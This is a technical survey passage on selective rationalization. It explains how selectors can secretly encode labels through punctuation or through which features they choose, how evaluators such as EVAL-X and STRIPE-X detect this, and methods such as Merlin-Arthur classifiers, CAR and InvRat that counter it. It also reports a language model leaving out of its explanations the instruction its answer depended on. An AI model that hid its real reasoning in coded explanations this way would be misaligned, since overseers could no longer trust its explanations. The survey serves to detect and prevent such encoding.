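On the handwritten digits, L2X's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, barely above guessing. On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, it fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Retraining a predictor on the selected features would not have revealed this, because the new predictor would have learned the code too.

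A perfect evaluator's scores can be calculated for the two-sentence reviews. The evaluator assigns a probability of 0.9 to a match on sentence 1 and 0.7 to a match on sentence 2. Losses in the table are in bits, and the last column is explained below.

| Selector | Loss in the game | Accuracy in the game | EVAL-X loss | EVAL-X accuracy | Information in the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sentence 1 | 0.469 | 90% | 0.469 | 90% | 0 |
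| Sentence 1 if the tones agree, otherwise 2 | 0.425 | 90% | 0.700 | 70% | 0.184 |
| Sentence 2 if the tones agree, otherwise 1 | 0.425 | 90% | 0.650 | 90% | 0.316 |

The evaluator's loss ranks the three selectors correctly, in the reverse of their order in the game. Its accuracy detects only the code with the reversed reading. The subtler code gives the wrong confidence but always the right direction, so accuracy stays at 90%. Jethani and colleagues report accuracy and a ranking measure, but the loss would be a safer choice for codes of this kind.

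EVAL-X can also score a selection that encodes above one that doesn't. Puli and colleagues construct a case with three random bits, a, b and c. If c is 1, the label equals a in 90% of cases, and if c is 0, it equals b in 90% of cases. The selector may show only one bit. Always showing a gives an EVAL-X loss of 0.881 bits. Showing a when c is 1 and b when c is 0 gives 0.637 bits, the lowest loss possible with one bit. Yet this selection encodes, because the choice between a and b reveals c. Puli and colleagues prove that a selector with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but reaching that score here takes two bits, and the selector may show only one. Rationalization always imposes a limit on length.

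They therefore distinguish weak from strong detection. A weak detector guarantees only that the best-scoring explanations don't encode. A strong detector gives every explanation that encodes a lower score than every explanation that doesn't. EVAL-X is a weak detector. Tests that check whether the unselected features still predict the label are not even weak detectors. In the three-bit example, once the selector has taken the relevant bit, the other two don't help predict the label, so the encoding selection gets a perfect score.

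Their own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts from the EVAL-X score a penalty proportional to the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice, given the selected words. This mutual information, shown in the last column of the table, is zero exactly when the selector does not encode. They prove that for any pair of selectors, one that encodes and one that does not, a large enough penalty weight gives the encoding selector the lower score. The necessary weight depends on the pair, so a selector that encodes faintly enough could still score well at a fixed weight. They used a weight of 20 throughout.

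Both tests are only as reliable as the models they learn. Puli and colleagues describe an evaluator that has wrongly learned to associate one noise feature with the label 1 and another with the label 0. A selector that shows the first feature whenever the label is 1 and the second whenever it is 0 gets a perfect EVAL-X score by selecting only noise. For text, the evaluator is trained on random halves of the input, but a rationale is usually a single continuous passage that makes up a tenth of a review, so the evaluator may be least reliable on the selections it has to score.

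Puli and colleagues tested REAL-X, a training method that Jethani and colleagues had designed to prevent encoding, on pictures that each contained two photographs of cats or dogs and a coloured patch. The colour determined which photograph set the label. REAL-X could select only one patch per picture, and it always selected the photograph that set the label and left out the colour. STRIPE-X flagged this as encoding.

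They also found encoding in a model that had never been trained with the game. They gave short reviews to the language model Llama 3. Each review describes the writer's day with one adjective and a film with another, and some end with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The model had to classify the opinion of the film and list all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the closing instruction that determined which adjective applied. Developers sometimes train smaller models on explanations like these, and these models could learn to ignore the sentence on which the answer depends.

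## Changing the payoff with extra players

If a code or a shortcut has the highest payoff, any pair of networks that optimises well will tend to converge on it, so restarts, exploration and soft attention don't protect against it. The payoff itself has to change, and several methods change it by training at least one more network so that certain wrong selections lower the payoff. Which wrong selections the extra network can detect depends on its input, and none of the methods below rules out every wrong solution.

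### A predictor for the words left out

If the selector signals the label with a comma, the words that express the reviewer's opinion remain among the unselected ones. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* uses this to penalise encoding. Its complement predictor reads only the unselected words, and the selector has to make it fail by a margin h:

- The predictor minimises its loss L_p on the selected words.
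- The complement predictor minimises its loss L_c on the unselected words.
- The selector minimises L_p + λ · max(L_p − L_c + h, 0), plus penalties for rationales that are too long or too fragmented.

The middle term is zero once the complement predictor's loss exceeds the predictor's by h, so the selector gains nothing by widening the gap further.

Adding a complement predictor, which reads the sentence the selector leaves out, is enough to remove the code from the invented two-sentence reviews. In that code, the selector showed sentence 1 if the tones agreed and sentence 2 if they didn't. The predictor's loss was 0.425 bits, against 0.469 for the honest selection, which always shows sentence 1. Under the honest selection, the complement predictor has a loss of 0.881 bits, which is 0.412 more than the predictor's. Under the code, the omitted sentence identifies the kind of review as well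 as the shown one does, so both predictors have a loss of 0.425 bits. With a margin of 0.4 bits, the selector gets a penalty of 0.4λ for using the code and none for the honest selection, so the honest selection has the better payoff whenever λ is above 0.11.

Under the paper's theorem, a selector is a global optimum of the game if it meets three conditions: the rationale predicts the label as well as the full text does, the unselected words leave at least h more uncertainty about the label than the rationale does, and the rationale respects the limits on length and fragmentation. Such a selector brings every term of the objective to its minimum, but it may not exist. In the two-sentence reviews, only the two codes predict the label as well as the full text does while selecting a single sentence, and neither meets the second condition. The theorem therefore doesn't apply there, although the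 game now ranks the selections correctly.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training reaches the optimum. It assumes that both predictors have fully adapted, but in practice three networks adapt to one another at once. If the predictor has learned to use only a poor selection, the selector still has no incentive to change, and the complement predictor doesn't retrain the predictor. The selector also learns from a noisy policy gradient, and its reward differs from the theorem's objective because the researchers replaced the two prediction losses with accuracies to keep training stable.

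In the experiments, the complement predictor had the largest effect where encoding was worst. The label-aware selector receives a guess at the label, and adding the complement predictor raised its precision from 68.4% to 85.7% and its recall from 59.6% to 79.4%, while accuracy fell by less than a point. With an ordinary selector, precision hardly changed, but recall rose from 80.0% to 85.2%. On the swamp-water review, the full model selected "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

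The words left out still carried a good deal of information. On the reviews with only remarks about appearance, the omitted words predicted the label with 73.6% accuracy, down from 85.8% without the extra player. When two people guessed the sentiment from texts with the rationale hidden, they were right 58.0% of the time for the full model and 63.5% for RNP. On a task of matching similar forum questions, the label-aware version with the complement predictor scored 48.6 on a ranking measure using the selected words and 48.4 using the rest, so training had produced almost no margin between the two.

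A code can also survive when the game is played perfectly. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, construct one from four film reviews in which the word "The" stands for a negation. A simple version works like this:

| Review | Label | Selected | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | Positive | good | The film was |
| The film was bad | Negative | bad | The film was |
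| The film was not good | Negative | The, good | film was not |
| The film was not bad | Positive | The, bad | film was not |

The predictor learns that "The" reverses the adjective, and its predictions are always right. Each set of leftover words occurs once in each class, so the complement predictor can only guess. But every review contains "The", and the selector never shows "not", the word that actually reverses the meaning. Selecting "not good" and "not bad" gives both predictors the same losses, so the game's payoff is the same for the explanation and the code. A penalty on fragmentation could separate them, but in this method it applies only above a set number of pieces. Wäldchen and colleagues don't expect such codes to be common in practice, but they argue that any guarantee for this game would have to rule them out.

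### A rival that copies the evidence

Good evidence for a negative label should be hard to find in positive reviews. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, build a game on this idea, which they call CAR. It produces a separate rationale for each class, much like a list of pros and cons. Three players compete over the evidence for "negative":

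- An honest selector reads negative reviews and picks words from them.
- A rival selector reads positive reviews and picks words that could pass for evidence of a negative one.
- A discriminator reads a selection and estimates the probability that it came from the honest selector. Its loss is the cross-entropy of that estimate.

Both selectors try to raise the discriminator's estimate. Three more players have the same roles for "positive". In the implementation, the honest selector and its rival are one network that also receives the true label during training. Because the label isn't available later, the method always runs the network as the honest selector after training.

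The argument against codes treats a review as an unordered set of words. Suppose word i occurs in a share Pᵢ of negative reviews and a share Qᵢ of positive ones. The honest selector shows it in a share pᵢ of negative reviews, which can't exceed Pᵢ, and the rival shows it in a share qᵢ of positive reviews, which can't exceed Qᵢ. The rival does best when the discriminator can't tell the two apart, so it copies the honest selector as far as its own texts allow:

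qᵢ = min(pᵢ, Qᵢ)

Every review contains a full stop, so if the honest selector shows it in 40% of negative reviews, the rival shows it in 40% of positive ones. With balanced classes, the discriminator then gives the full stop a 50% probability of coming from a negative review. Now suppose that "stale" occurs in 30% of negative reviews and 5% of positive ones. If the honest selector shows it whenever it occurs, the rival can show it in only 5% of positive reviews, and the discriminator gives it a probability of 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or 86%, of coming from a negative review.

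The honest selector therefore gains only from words with Pᵢ > Qᵢ. Chang and colleagues prove that, under a tight limit on length, the selector picks a set of such words and shows each of them every time it occurs, with at most one exception. This set maximises a measure of information about that one class. At this equilibrium, the selector gains nothing from using the punctuation code.

The proof assumes that words occur independently within each class and that each selector decides about each word independently. Negation violates both assumptions. In the four film reviews, "good", "bad" and "not" are each equally frequent in the two classes, so under the theory the honest selector has no informative words to select, even though the text always determines the label.

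Real selectors read whole reviews, so they can pick "not" and "good" together, a combination that neither positive review contains. The rival can also defeat the code that fooled the complement predictor by copying it, taking "The" and "good" from "The film was good". But it can copy genuine evidence too, by taking "bad" from "not bad". Chang and colleagues warned the people who judged their rationales about this trick.

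With about 10% of the words selected, CAR raised F1 over RNP from 56.2% to 59.9% for appearance and from 47.5% to 50.9% for palate, but lowered it from 57.3% to 40.1% for aroma. Chang and colleagues suggest that passages marked for aroma often mix praise and criticism, so a selector that picks only one of the two misses part of them and fills its quota of words with remarks that have the right sentiment but are about something else. People who read only the rationales named both the aspect and the sentiment correctly more often with CAR than with RNP for palate (68% against 50%), but less often for aroma (42% against 57%). The researchers chose each method's settings by its score on the annotated test reviews, so the absolute figures are probably somewhat high.

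CAR doesn't remove shortcuts, because it rewards any word that is more frequent in one class, whatever the reason. If a comma opens 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, the rival can copy it in only 20% of its texts, so the discriminator gives the comma an 80% probability of coming from a positive review.

### An attacker aimed at the predictor

Liu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, keep the original pair and add an attacker, a second selector with the opposite goal. They reason that a full stop that has come to mean "positive" only through the selector's choices must also occur in negative reviews, where an attacker can find it. Their method, A2I, has these objectives for two classes:

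- The selector and the predictor minimise the usual loss on the rationale.
- The attacker picks a fragment of the same review and minimises the predictor's loss on the wrong label.
- The predictor also minimises its cross-entropy on the attacker's fragment against a target of 50% for each class.

Training alternates between the attacker and the other two networks, so the predictor learns to treat whatever fragments currently mislead it as noise. The attacker can select only a limited amount of text, but it is not penalized for selecting separate fragments, because meaningless patterns are often scattered through the text.

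A review can also contain real praise and real criticism, and the attacker may then pick genuine evidence for the other class. Liu and colleagues calculate what happens to a phrase that occurs in a share P₁ of positive reviews and P₂ of negative ones. In the worst case, the selector shows it in every positive review that contains it, and the attacker in every negative one. The predictor's probability of "positive" for that phrase then settles at

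f = 1 − P₂ / (2(P₁ + P₂))

If praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, this value is never below 0.75. They take this as reassurance that the attacker doesn't destroy real evidence.

However, the formula also holds for meaningless patterns. A full stop occurs in every review, so P₁ and P₂ are both 1 and f is again 0.75. A selector that can tell the label from the whole text could still show full stops for positive reviews and commas for negative ones, and the predictor would be right every time. This code's loss would rise from zero to 0.415 bits. Evidence found in only one class would have a loss of zero, so the attacker gives the selector a reason to prefer it. But if the length limit leaves every honest rationale with more than 0.415 bits of uncertainty, the code still has the better payoff.

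The measured attack rates suggest that training did not settle on the full-stop code. Against ordinary RNP, the attacker changed the predicted label in a very large share of the beer reviews. Once the predictor also trained on the attacker's fragments, the success rate fell to about 50%, whereas against the full-stop code it would have stayed near 100%. A rate of 50% is also less serious than it may seem, because the measure counts a flip however weak the prediction is. A predictor that very slightly favours "positive" on every neutral fragment would lose to the attacker on all negative reviews and on no positive ones.

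The high rate for RNP is weaker evidence of encoding than Liu and colleagues suggest. The attacker may have flipped the label by selecting meaningless patterns, but it could also have done so by selecting real criticism of another aspect, or "bad" from "not bad".

Rationale F1 improved in all nine comparisons with RNP on the beer reviews (figures in percent, before and after adding the attacker):

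| Share of words selected | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 48.8 → 57.8 | 63.7 → 66.6 | 58.7 → 62.0 |
| About 20% | 72.1 → 76.2 | 49.8 → 54.5 | 58.8 → 59.7 |
| About 30% | 65.7 → 73.3 | 52.0 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 43.7 |

The largest gain is 9.0 points. On the hotel reviews, F1 for service rose more, from 33.5% to 47.1%, though the RNP figure there comes from an earlier paper.

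All the text experiments used a single random seed. Liu and colleagues argue that twelve settings with the same seed are enough to rule out luck. The consistent direction of the gains supports them, but it is weak evidence for the size of any one gain. Their graph experiments, which used five seeds, give an idea of how much results vary between seeds. In one of them, F1 rose from 36.4% to 40.0%, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.5 points. If text runs vary as much, the 0.9-point gain for palate could easily be chance.

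Liu and colleagues used the cleaned beer data because they were targeting associations that the selector creates. The attacker can do little about associations already in the data, because it can't show the predictor a misleading comma in a review that doesn't contain one.

### Shortcuts already in the data

The shared payoff depends on how well the selected words predict the label, and a shortcut can predict it as well as the real reason does. *Invariant Rationalization* illustrates this with three features of a beer review whose label is the smell rating. The remark about smell determines the rating, and the overall verdict partly results from the rating. The remark about palate has no direct link to the rating but tends to agree with the other two features. In the paper's numerical example, each feature matches the label in 90% of reviews and so has a loss of 0.469 bits. The payoff therefore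 does not favor the remark about smell over the other two.

A complement predictor makes the problem worse because it can use the verdict if the selector leaves it out. The selector therefore has an incentive to include every shortcut it can fit in. The 2020 paper excluded the three-player game from its test with added punctuation marks because the game would have to select those marks.

Distinguishing the remark about smell from the other two requires extra information. The paper uses the source of each example, called its environment. Different brands of beer could be environments, because some smell better and others look better. The key assumption is that the real reason relates to the label in the same way in every environment, while a shortcut's relation to the label varies.

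Suppose that 50% of the beers from one source smell pleasant and 60% of those from another do. The remark about smell still matches the rating 90% of the time in both sources. How reliably the verdict indicates the rating differs between them, even though the rating influences the verdict in the same way in both. In the second source, 92.6% of good verdicts come with a good rating and 86.7% of bad verdicts come with a bad one. Knowing the source would therefore slightly improve a prediction of the rating from the verdict alone, but not a prediction from the remark about smell.

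The method, InvRat, turns this into a game with three players:

- One predictor reads the rationale Z and minimises its loss L_i.
- A second predictor reads the rationale and the source E, and minimises its loss L_e.
- The selector minimises L_i + λ · h(L_i − L_e), where h is an increasing function.

When both predictors have fully adapted, L_i equals H(Y|Z) and L_e equals H(Y|Z, E). The difference is zero exactly when the source E gives no information about Y beyond what the rationale Z gives. The selector cooperates with the predictor that isn't given the source and competes with the one that is. The paper also proves that in its three-feature model, selecting the real cause minimises the loss in the worst possible new environment. The proof assumes enough data, flexible predictors and training that reaches the global optimum.

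The incentive can be very weak. With equal numbers of reviews from the two sources, knowing the source lowers the loss on the verdict by only about 0.0017 bits. In the pooled data, the verdict also has a lower loss than the remark about smell, by almost the same amount. If h simply returns the difference, λ has to be about 1 before the selector prefers the remark about smell. The noise of ordinary training could easily hide such a small difference.

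The paper's film-review test used a much stronger contrast. The added punctuation matched the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 70% in the other. For a predictor that already sees the punctuation, knowing the half adds 0.047 bits of information about the label, almost thirty times as much. Unlike RNP, InvRat never selected the added marks. In the test set, where the marks usually pointed to the wrong label, InvRat was 87.1% accurate and RNP 72.3%.

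For the beer reviews, the researchers used data that the usual cleaning throws away. They measured how well the ratings of other aspects predicted the target rating and formed two environments of 5,000 reviews each, one with very strong correlations and one with slightly weaker ones. With rationales of 20 words, the results were as follows, all in percent:

| Method | Appearance: accuracy | Appearance: F1 | Aroma: F1 | Palate: F1 |
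|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 77.7 | 12.3 | 34.3 | 21.6 |
| Three-player game | 82.6 | 14.5 | 35.8 | 22.6 |
| InvRat | 81.3 | 53.5 | 42.6 | 48.0 |

The three-player game was the most accurate on appearance, but its rationales barely overlapped with the marked words. InvRat's advantage varied, and InvRat only matched the three-player game on aroma with ten-word rationales.

InvRat can't remove a shortcut that is equally reliable in every environment. If the punctuation had matched the label 80% of the time in both halves of the film reviews, knowing the half would not have improved prediction, and the selector could have used the marks without penalty. InvRat also can't stop the selector from encoding the label. If the text determines the label, the selector can signal it with commas and full stops, and there is no penalty because both predictors have zero loss. And if the evidence means different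 things in different sources, for example because the reviewers of one brand are harsher, the game penalises the right selection.

Invariant rationalization also needs to know where the training examples came from. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (2021) applies the same three players to toxic-language detection and keeps that requirement. *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations* (2022) instead creates its own environments for data on molecules and polymers. It treats the part of a graph outside the rationale as the environment and replaces it to produce new training examples. This relies on the selection already being roughly right, because replacing part of the real reason would leave the example with the wrong label.

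### A helpful selector, a deceptive one and a bound

Merlin-Arthur classifiers, the method of Wäldchen and colleagues, provide a lower bound on how informative a trained selector's rationales are, which none of the games so far does. The bound is based largely on error rates measurable on test data. The names come from a type of proof in complexity theory. Merlin is a helpful selector, Morgana a deceptive one, and Arthur a predictor who doesn't know which of them chose the features and may answer "don't know".

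- Merlin minimises the predictor's loss on the correct class, L_M.
- Morgana tries to make the predictor name a wrong class. She maximises L_D, the negative logarithm of the total probability that the predictor gives to the correct class and "don't know".
- Arthur minimises (1 − γ)L_M + γL_D, with γ above one half in the experiments.

The paper uses pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain sea and sky, to explain the effect on codes. Merlin might show the sea for boats and the sky for islands. Morgana can then show the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur answers "island". To avoid such errors, Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. This makes the code useless to Merlin, who has to switch to features that Morgana can't find in the other class.

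The "don't know" option makes this opponent more effective than Liu and colleagues' attacker in the worst case calculated above. Suppose Merlin shows a full stop in every positive review and Morgana shows one in every negative review. With balanced classes, Arthur's best response gives "positive" a probability of 1 − γ and "don't know" a probability of γ. When γ is above one half, Arthur answers "don't know" and the code fails. The predictor in A2I had no such option and still answered "positive" with 75% confidence.

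Two error rates go into the bound. The completeness error ε_c is the share of examples on which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's features, and the soundness error ε_s is the share on which Morgana gets him to name the wrong one. Both are taken for the worse of the two classes. The bound concerns the average precision Pr(M), which is unrelated to the overlap with human-marked words. Take the features that Merlin selects from one example, find all other examples that contain them, and ask how many belong to the same class. Pr(M) is the average of that share, and it satisfies

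Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s/B)

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The relative success rate α compares how often Morgana succeeds with how often Merlin does, on examples where one of Merlin's persuasive features is available. When Morgana is weak, α is low and her failures prove little. The precision gives a bound of H(Y) − H_b(Pr(M)) on the average mutual information, where H_b is the binary entropy.

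The remaining quantity, κ, measures what Wäldchen and colleagues call asymmetric feature correlation. Their example has two classes of pictures. In class A, six pictures show one fish each, all different, and the seventh shows six different fruits. In class B, six pictures show one of those fruits each, and the seventh shows all six fish. Each fish appears in one picture of each class, so seeing it gives no information about the class. But if Merlin shows a fish whenever he can and Arthur answers "A", they are right about six of the seven pictures in class A. Morgana can use a fish to fool Arthur only in the one class B picture that contains them all. Both error rates are 1/7, although the precision is 50%, no better than guessing. Here κ is 6, and the bound gives 36%, which is correct but of little use.

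This wrong solution also remains in the three-player game because the complement predictor can exploit it only in the same two crowded pictures. With more fish and fruits, those two pictures become a negligible share of the data.

How much the bound is worth therefore depends heavily on κ. Take balanced classes, an equally strong Merlin and Morgana, a completeness error of 5% and a soundness error of 1%:

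| κ | Lower bound on precision | Lower bound on information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0.67 bits |
| 10 | 85% | 0.40 bits |
| 100 | 44% | None |

In general, neither κ nor α can be estimated from data. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most the number of possible selections per example. If a selection is an unbroken run of fifteen words, a 150-word review has 136 of them. With κ at this worst-case value and the same completeness error, a guarantee of 90% precision requires that Morgana succeed in no more than about 4 reviews in 10,000. They conjecture that even when a dataset contains a feature set with a large κ, finding it would be computationally hard for Merlin.

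They tested the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, where small groups of pixels recur in enough images to measure the precision directly. The bound was always below the measured precision. It was close for large selections but much looser for small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the classes.

A second experiment, on census records, used a penalty to try to make Merlin hide the real reason for a classification. The classifier had to accept men and reject women, and Merlin could show one feature per person, with a penalty for showing "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so the choice of feature revealed the person's sex. With Morgana, Merlin showed "sex" despite the penalty. A much larger penalty did make Merlin hide it, but accuracy fell to 45%.

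The researchers had removed marital status and relationship from these records because both correlate strongly with sex. When they kept these features, Merlin could use them to convey a person's sex. The bound still holds in that case because the features are informative about the class, but it doesn't guarantee that they are a causal reason for it.

The bound is proved for two classes, with labels that the input fully determines. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) extends it to many classes by setting each class against all the others. Its selectors also pick a few concepts instead of pixels, from a list that describes the image. A separate network produces this list and stays fixed during the game.

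This made the game workable on harder images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the pixel version named the right class in 15.3% of cases and the concept version in 83.3%. On the much larger ImageNet, the figures were 35.1% and 67.0%, though a simple linear classifier on concepts reached 68.6% without any game. The pixel version still scored at least 96% on soundness on both datasets. However, an Arthur who always answers "don't know" would score 100%, so a high soundness score means little unless completeness is also high.

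Turan and colleagues don't compute the information bound in their experiments. The bound still depends on κ and α, and measuring the precision directly would require the same selected concepts to recur across images, which rarely happens when concepts have continuous values. They use the theory to motivate the method.

They also tested shortcuts, using computer-generated scenes in which an irrelevant property, such as the colour of a cube, was correlated with the class during training but not in the test. When every training image contained the shortcut, the game's accuracy on scenes with three classes fell from 99.4% on images with the shortcut to 94.2% on "clean" images without it. A nonlinear classifier that used the same concepts without a game did slightly better on the clean images, at 95.0%. On scenes with seven classes, the game did better than the classifier on clean images, at 92.2%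 against 90.7%, but this was still about six points below the game's accuracy on images with the shortcut. Adding a few clean images to the training data helped the game more than the classifier. With 105 of them, about 1% of the data, the game reached 97.1% on the clean three-class test, against 94.8% for the classifier.

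## Changing how the two players learn

The selector and the predictor can in principle escape an inferior equilibrium without an extra player, so several methods change only how the two are trained. Some leave every best response unchanged but make training less likely to reach the worse equilibrium. Others train the predictor on something other than the selector's choices, which changes the selector's best response and can make a code score worse than the honest selection.

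### Slowing the predictor

The learning rate sets how far each update moves a network's parameters, and RNP normally uses the same rate for both networks. While developing FR, a method with a shared encoder, Liu and colleagues varied the two rates separately. RNP's rationales usually improved when the predictor learned more slowly than the selector, and F1 was highest when the predictor's rate was about one fifth of the selector's. *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) turned this observation into a method called DR, which changes only the learning rates in RNP.

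A predictor that learns quickly soon adapts to whatever words an untrained selector passes on, and the two players get stuck with that kind of selection. When the predictor learns more slowly, it has learned little about those words by the time the selector's choices change.

The invented two-sentence payoff table gives this argument some support. With equal step sizes, gradient training reaches the better equilibrium from 54% of starting points. If the selector's steps are five times as large as the predictor's, the dividing line tilts to p + √5·q = 2/3 + 8√5/27, and the share rises to 63%. If the predictor's steps are five times as large as the selector's, the share falls to 42%.

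But this result depends on which mismatch has the lower payoff. In the table, the payoff is −20 when the selector picks sentence 2 for a predictor tuned to sentence 1, and −10 in the opposite case. If we swap those two numbers, slowing the predictor lowers the share from 54% to 42%. So a slow predictor doesn't help in every common-payoff game, and an argument for using one has to depend on something specific to rationalization.

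Liu and colleagues contrast DR with earlier work on unequal learning rates, which mostly concerned games with conflicting payoffs. One example is the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial data and another tries to tell them from real data. Researchers let the judging network learn faster so that training would converge to a local Nash equilibrium. Liu and colleagues argue that rationalization already converges, and that the difficulty is which equilibrium it reaches. DR therefore makes the judging network, here the predictor, learn more slowly.

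Their theoretical argument concerns how abruptly the predictor's output can change. The Lipschitz constant of the predictor f is the largest ratio between a difference in its outputs and the distance between the corresponding rationales:

L_c = sup |f(Zᵢ) − f(Zⱼ)| / d(Zᵢ, Zⱼ)

Let Zᵢ come from a negative review and Zⱼ from a positive one, let f be the predicted probability of "positive", and let εᵢ and εⱼ be the prediction errors. Then

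d(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) ≥ (1 − εᵢ − εⱼ) / L_c

With errors of 0.1 on both sides, a predictor with a constant of 16 can separate two rationales that are only 0.05 apart, while one with a constant of 2 can do so only if they are at least 0.4 apart. Punctuation marks are close together, while praise is far from criticism, so a predictor with a small constant can be confident and right only if the selector passes on words with a clear tone. On hotel reviews, Liu and colleagues found that the words people had marked in positive and negative reviews were much further apart than randomly chosen words.

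The paper's theorem assumes that two rationales are both informative with high probability once the distance between them passes some threshold. It concludes that a constant small enough to force them past that threshold makes them both informative with that probability. The deduction is correct but very short, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumption. "Informative" here means only that the words have a clear sentiment. Praise and criticism of a beer's colour are as far apart as praise and criticism of its smell, so smoothness doesn't prevent a shortcut. It doesn't rule out the two-sentence code either, because that code also uses sentences with a clear sentiment.

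To test the link, Liu and colleagues left the learning rates alone and applied spectral normalisation, which caps how far a layer can stretch its input, to the last layer of RNP's predictor. Rationale F1 rose from 73.2% to 76.7% for appearance, from 64.9% to 68.5% for aroma and from 61.5% to 63.9% for palate. Accuracy fell by 3.2, 0.8 and 5.4 points respectively. This is decent evidence that smoothness improves rationales, since nothing else changed. Liu and colleagues prefer a low learning rate because it keeps the constant small without a fixed cap, which must be chosen to suit each dataset and is hard to apply to recurrent and transformer networks.

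### One encoder for both players

In FR, the selector and the predictor share an encoder, which is a recurrent network in the experiments. The encoder turns each word of the review into a vector that also reflects the surrounding words, and a linear layer converts each vector into a selection probability. The same encoder then processes the rationale, and a second linear layer predicts the label from the result. Because the two players share all parameters outside these linear layers, neither can learn much faster than the other.

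The shared encoder also limits how wrong the predictor can be about sentences it never receives. Even if the selector always sends sentence 2, the encoder has to process sentence 1, because the selector needs a vector for each word in it. The predictor's output on sentence 1 therefore depends on features that training has already shaped.

Liu and colleagues call a word uninformative if adding it to any subset of the text leaves the label probabilities unchanged. According to a theorem in their paper, an optimally trained FR gives the same prediction for every rationale that contains only uninformative words, so such rationales can't separate the classes.

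The proof has gaps. It shows that adding an uninformative word to a review leaves the prediction unchanged, then relies on the mask over the other words also staying the same. But two different masks can produce the same prediction. The next step assumes that the encoder's vectors are equal whenever the selection probabilities are, but a linear layer that turns hundreds of numbers into one gives the same output for many different vectors. A flexible shared encoder can still represent a lone comma differently from a lone full stop, so a code built on the two marks still works. The payoff hasn't changed, so the code for the two-sentence reviews still beats the honest selection.

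Whether training finds such a code is a separate question, and one of the paper's experiments addresses it. Liu and colleagues first trained the selector to pick a review's first word if the label was one class and to leave it out if it was the other. They stopped once this code reached a certain accuracy, then trained the pair as usual on palate. Figures are percentages:

| Code's accuracy at the start (RNP, FR) | RNP accuracy | RNP F1 | FR accuracy | FR F1 |
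|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63.1, 62.2 | 87.2 | 43.9 | 84.0 | 59.6 |
| 66.6, 66.3 | 83.9 | 42.7 | 81.5 | 63.4 |
| 71.3, 70.8 | 84.1 | 10.8 | 88.3 | 58.1 |
| 75.5, 75.6 | 87.6 | 8.8 | 84.8 | 51.0 |

RNP seems to have kept and refined a stronger code, since its accuracy ended well above the code's original level while its rationales barely overlapped with the marked words. FR mostly stopped using the code.

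But the comparison may have favoured FR. Teaching the selector the code also taught its encoder to recognise the label from the full review. FR's predictor shares that encoder, while RNP's predictor started from random parameters. A fairer control would give RNP's predictor a copy of the pre-trained encoder and then let the two networks learn separately.

### Noise in the rationale

Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, attack the code on its way to the predictor. During training, their method replaces some of the selected words with random words from the vocabulary. It chooses them by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one document but rare in the others. A word with score wᵢ in a document of |d| words is replaced with probability

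rᵢ = p·|d| · (w_max − wᵢ) / Σⱼ (w_max − wⱼ)

where w_max is the highest score in the document and p sets the average rate. The most distinctive word always stays. A full stop, which occurs everywhere, has a score near zero and an above-average chance of replacement. The random substitutes are also mostly unremarkable words, so they rarely suggest a label of their own. After training, the method switches the noise off.

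The noise makes a punctuation code less effective. Suppose the text fully determines the label, and the selector signals that label by selecting either one comma or one full stop. If the noise replaces that mark in a quarter of reviews, the predictor has to guess in those reviews, and the average loss rises from zero to 0.25 bits. Words like "stale" survive the noise more often, so they become the better choice.

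However, the selector can get round the noise by repeating its signal. A fifteen-word rationale has plenty of room for three full stops instead of one. All three disappear in only 1.6% of reviews, so the loss drops back to about 0.016 bits. The noise also changes the words but not the mask, so a code based on position survives if the predictor can tell which positions are filled. It also rarely affects the two-sentence code, whose signal is in words with a strong tone.

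Storek and colleagues give a different account, in which the selector gradually learns the predictor's quirks and the noise keeps disrupting what it has learned. Both accounts imply less reliance on trivial words. The noise is not exploration in the game's sense under either account, because a random vocabulary word gives the predictor no practice with the rest of the review. Liu and colleagues provided that practice by replacing selected words with others from the same review.

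"Rationalization as a Cooperative Game Between a Selector and a Predictor" tests the idea on A2R, with the pre-trained language model BERT as the selector. A selector this powerful usually produces worse rationales, which fits the view that a good classifier is better at encoding. With noise, F1 rose by up to 21% in relative terms. The results are averages over five random seeds, more than most work in this field reports.

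### Predictors that have read the whole text

Another way to keep the predictor from adapting to poor selections is to compare it with one that has learned from complete texts. DMR, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues describe, first trains a teacher predictor on full texts. It then trains the ordinary predictor to produce, from the rationale, label probabilities close to those the teacher produces from the full text. DMR also penalises differences between the internal representations of the rationale and the full text.

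Penalizing the predictor for differing from the teacher's output doesn't discourage encoding, and in the two-sentence reviews it favours the code over honest selection. The teacher, which reads the full text, is 95.5% confident when the sentences' tones agree and 79.4% confident when they disagree. Under the code, the ordinary predictor matches both figures exactly. Under honest selection, the selector always shows sentence 1, so the predictor has to be 90% confident every time and can't match either figure.

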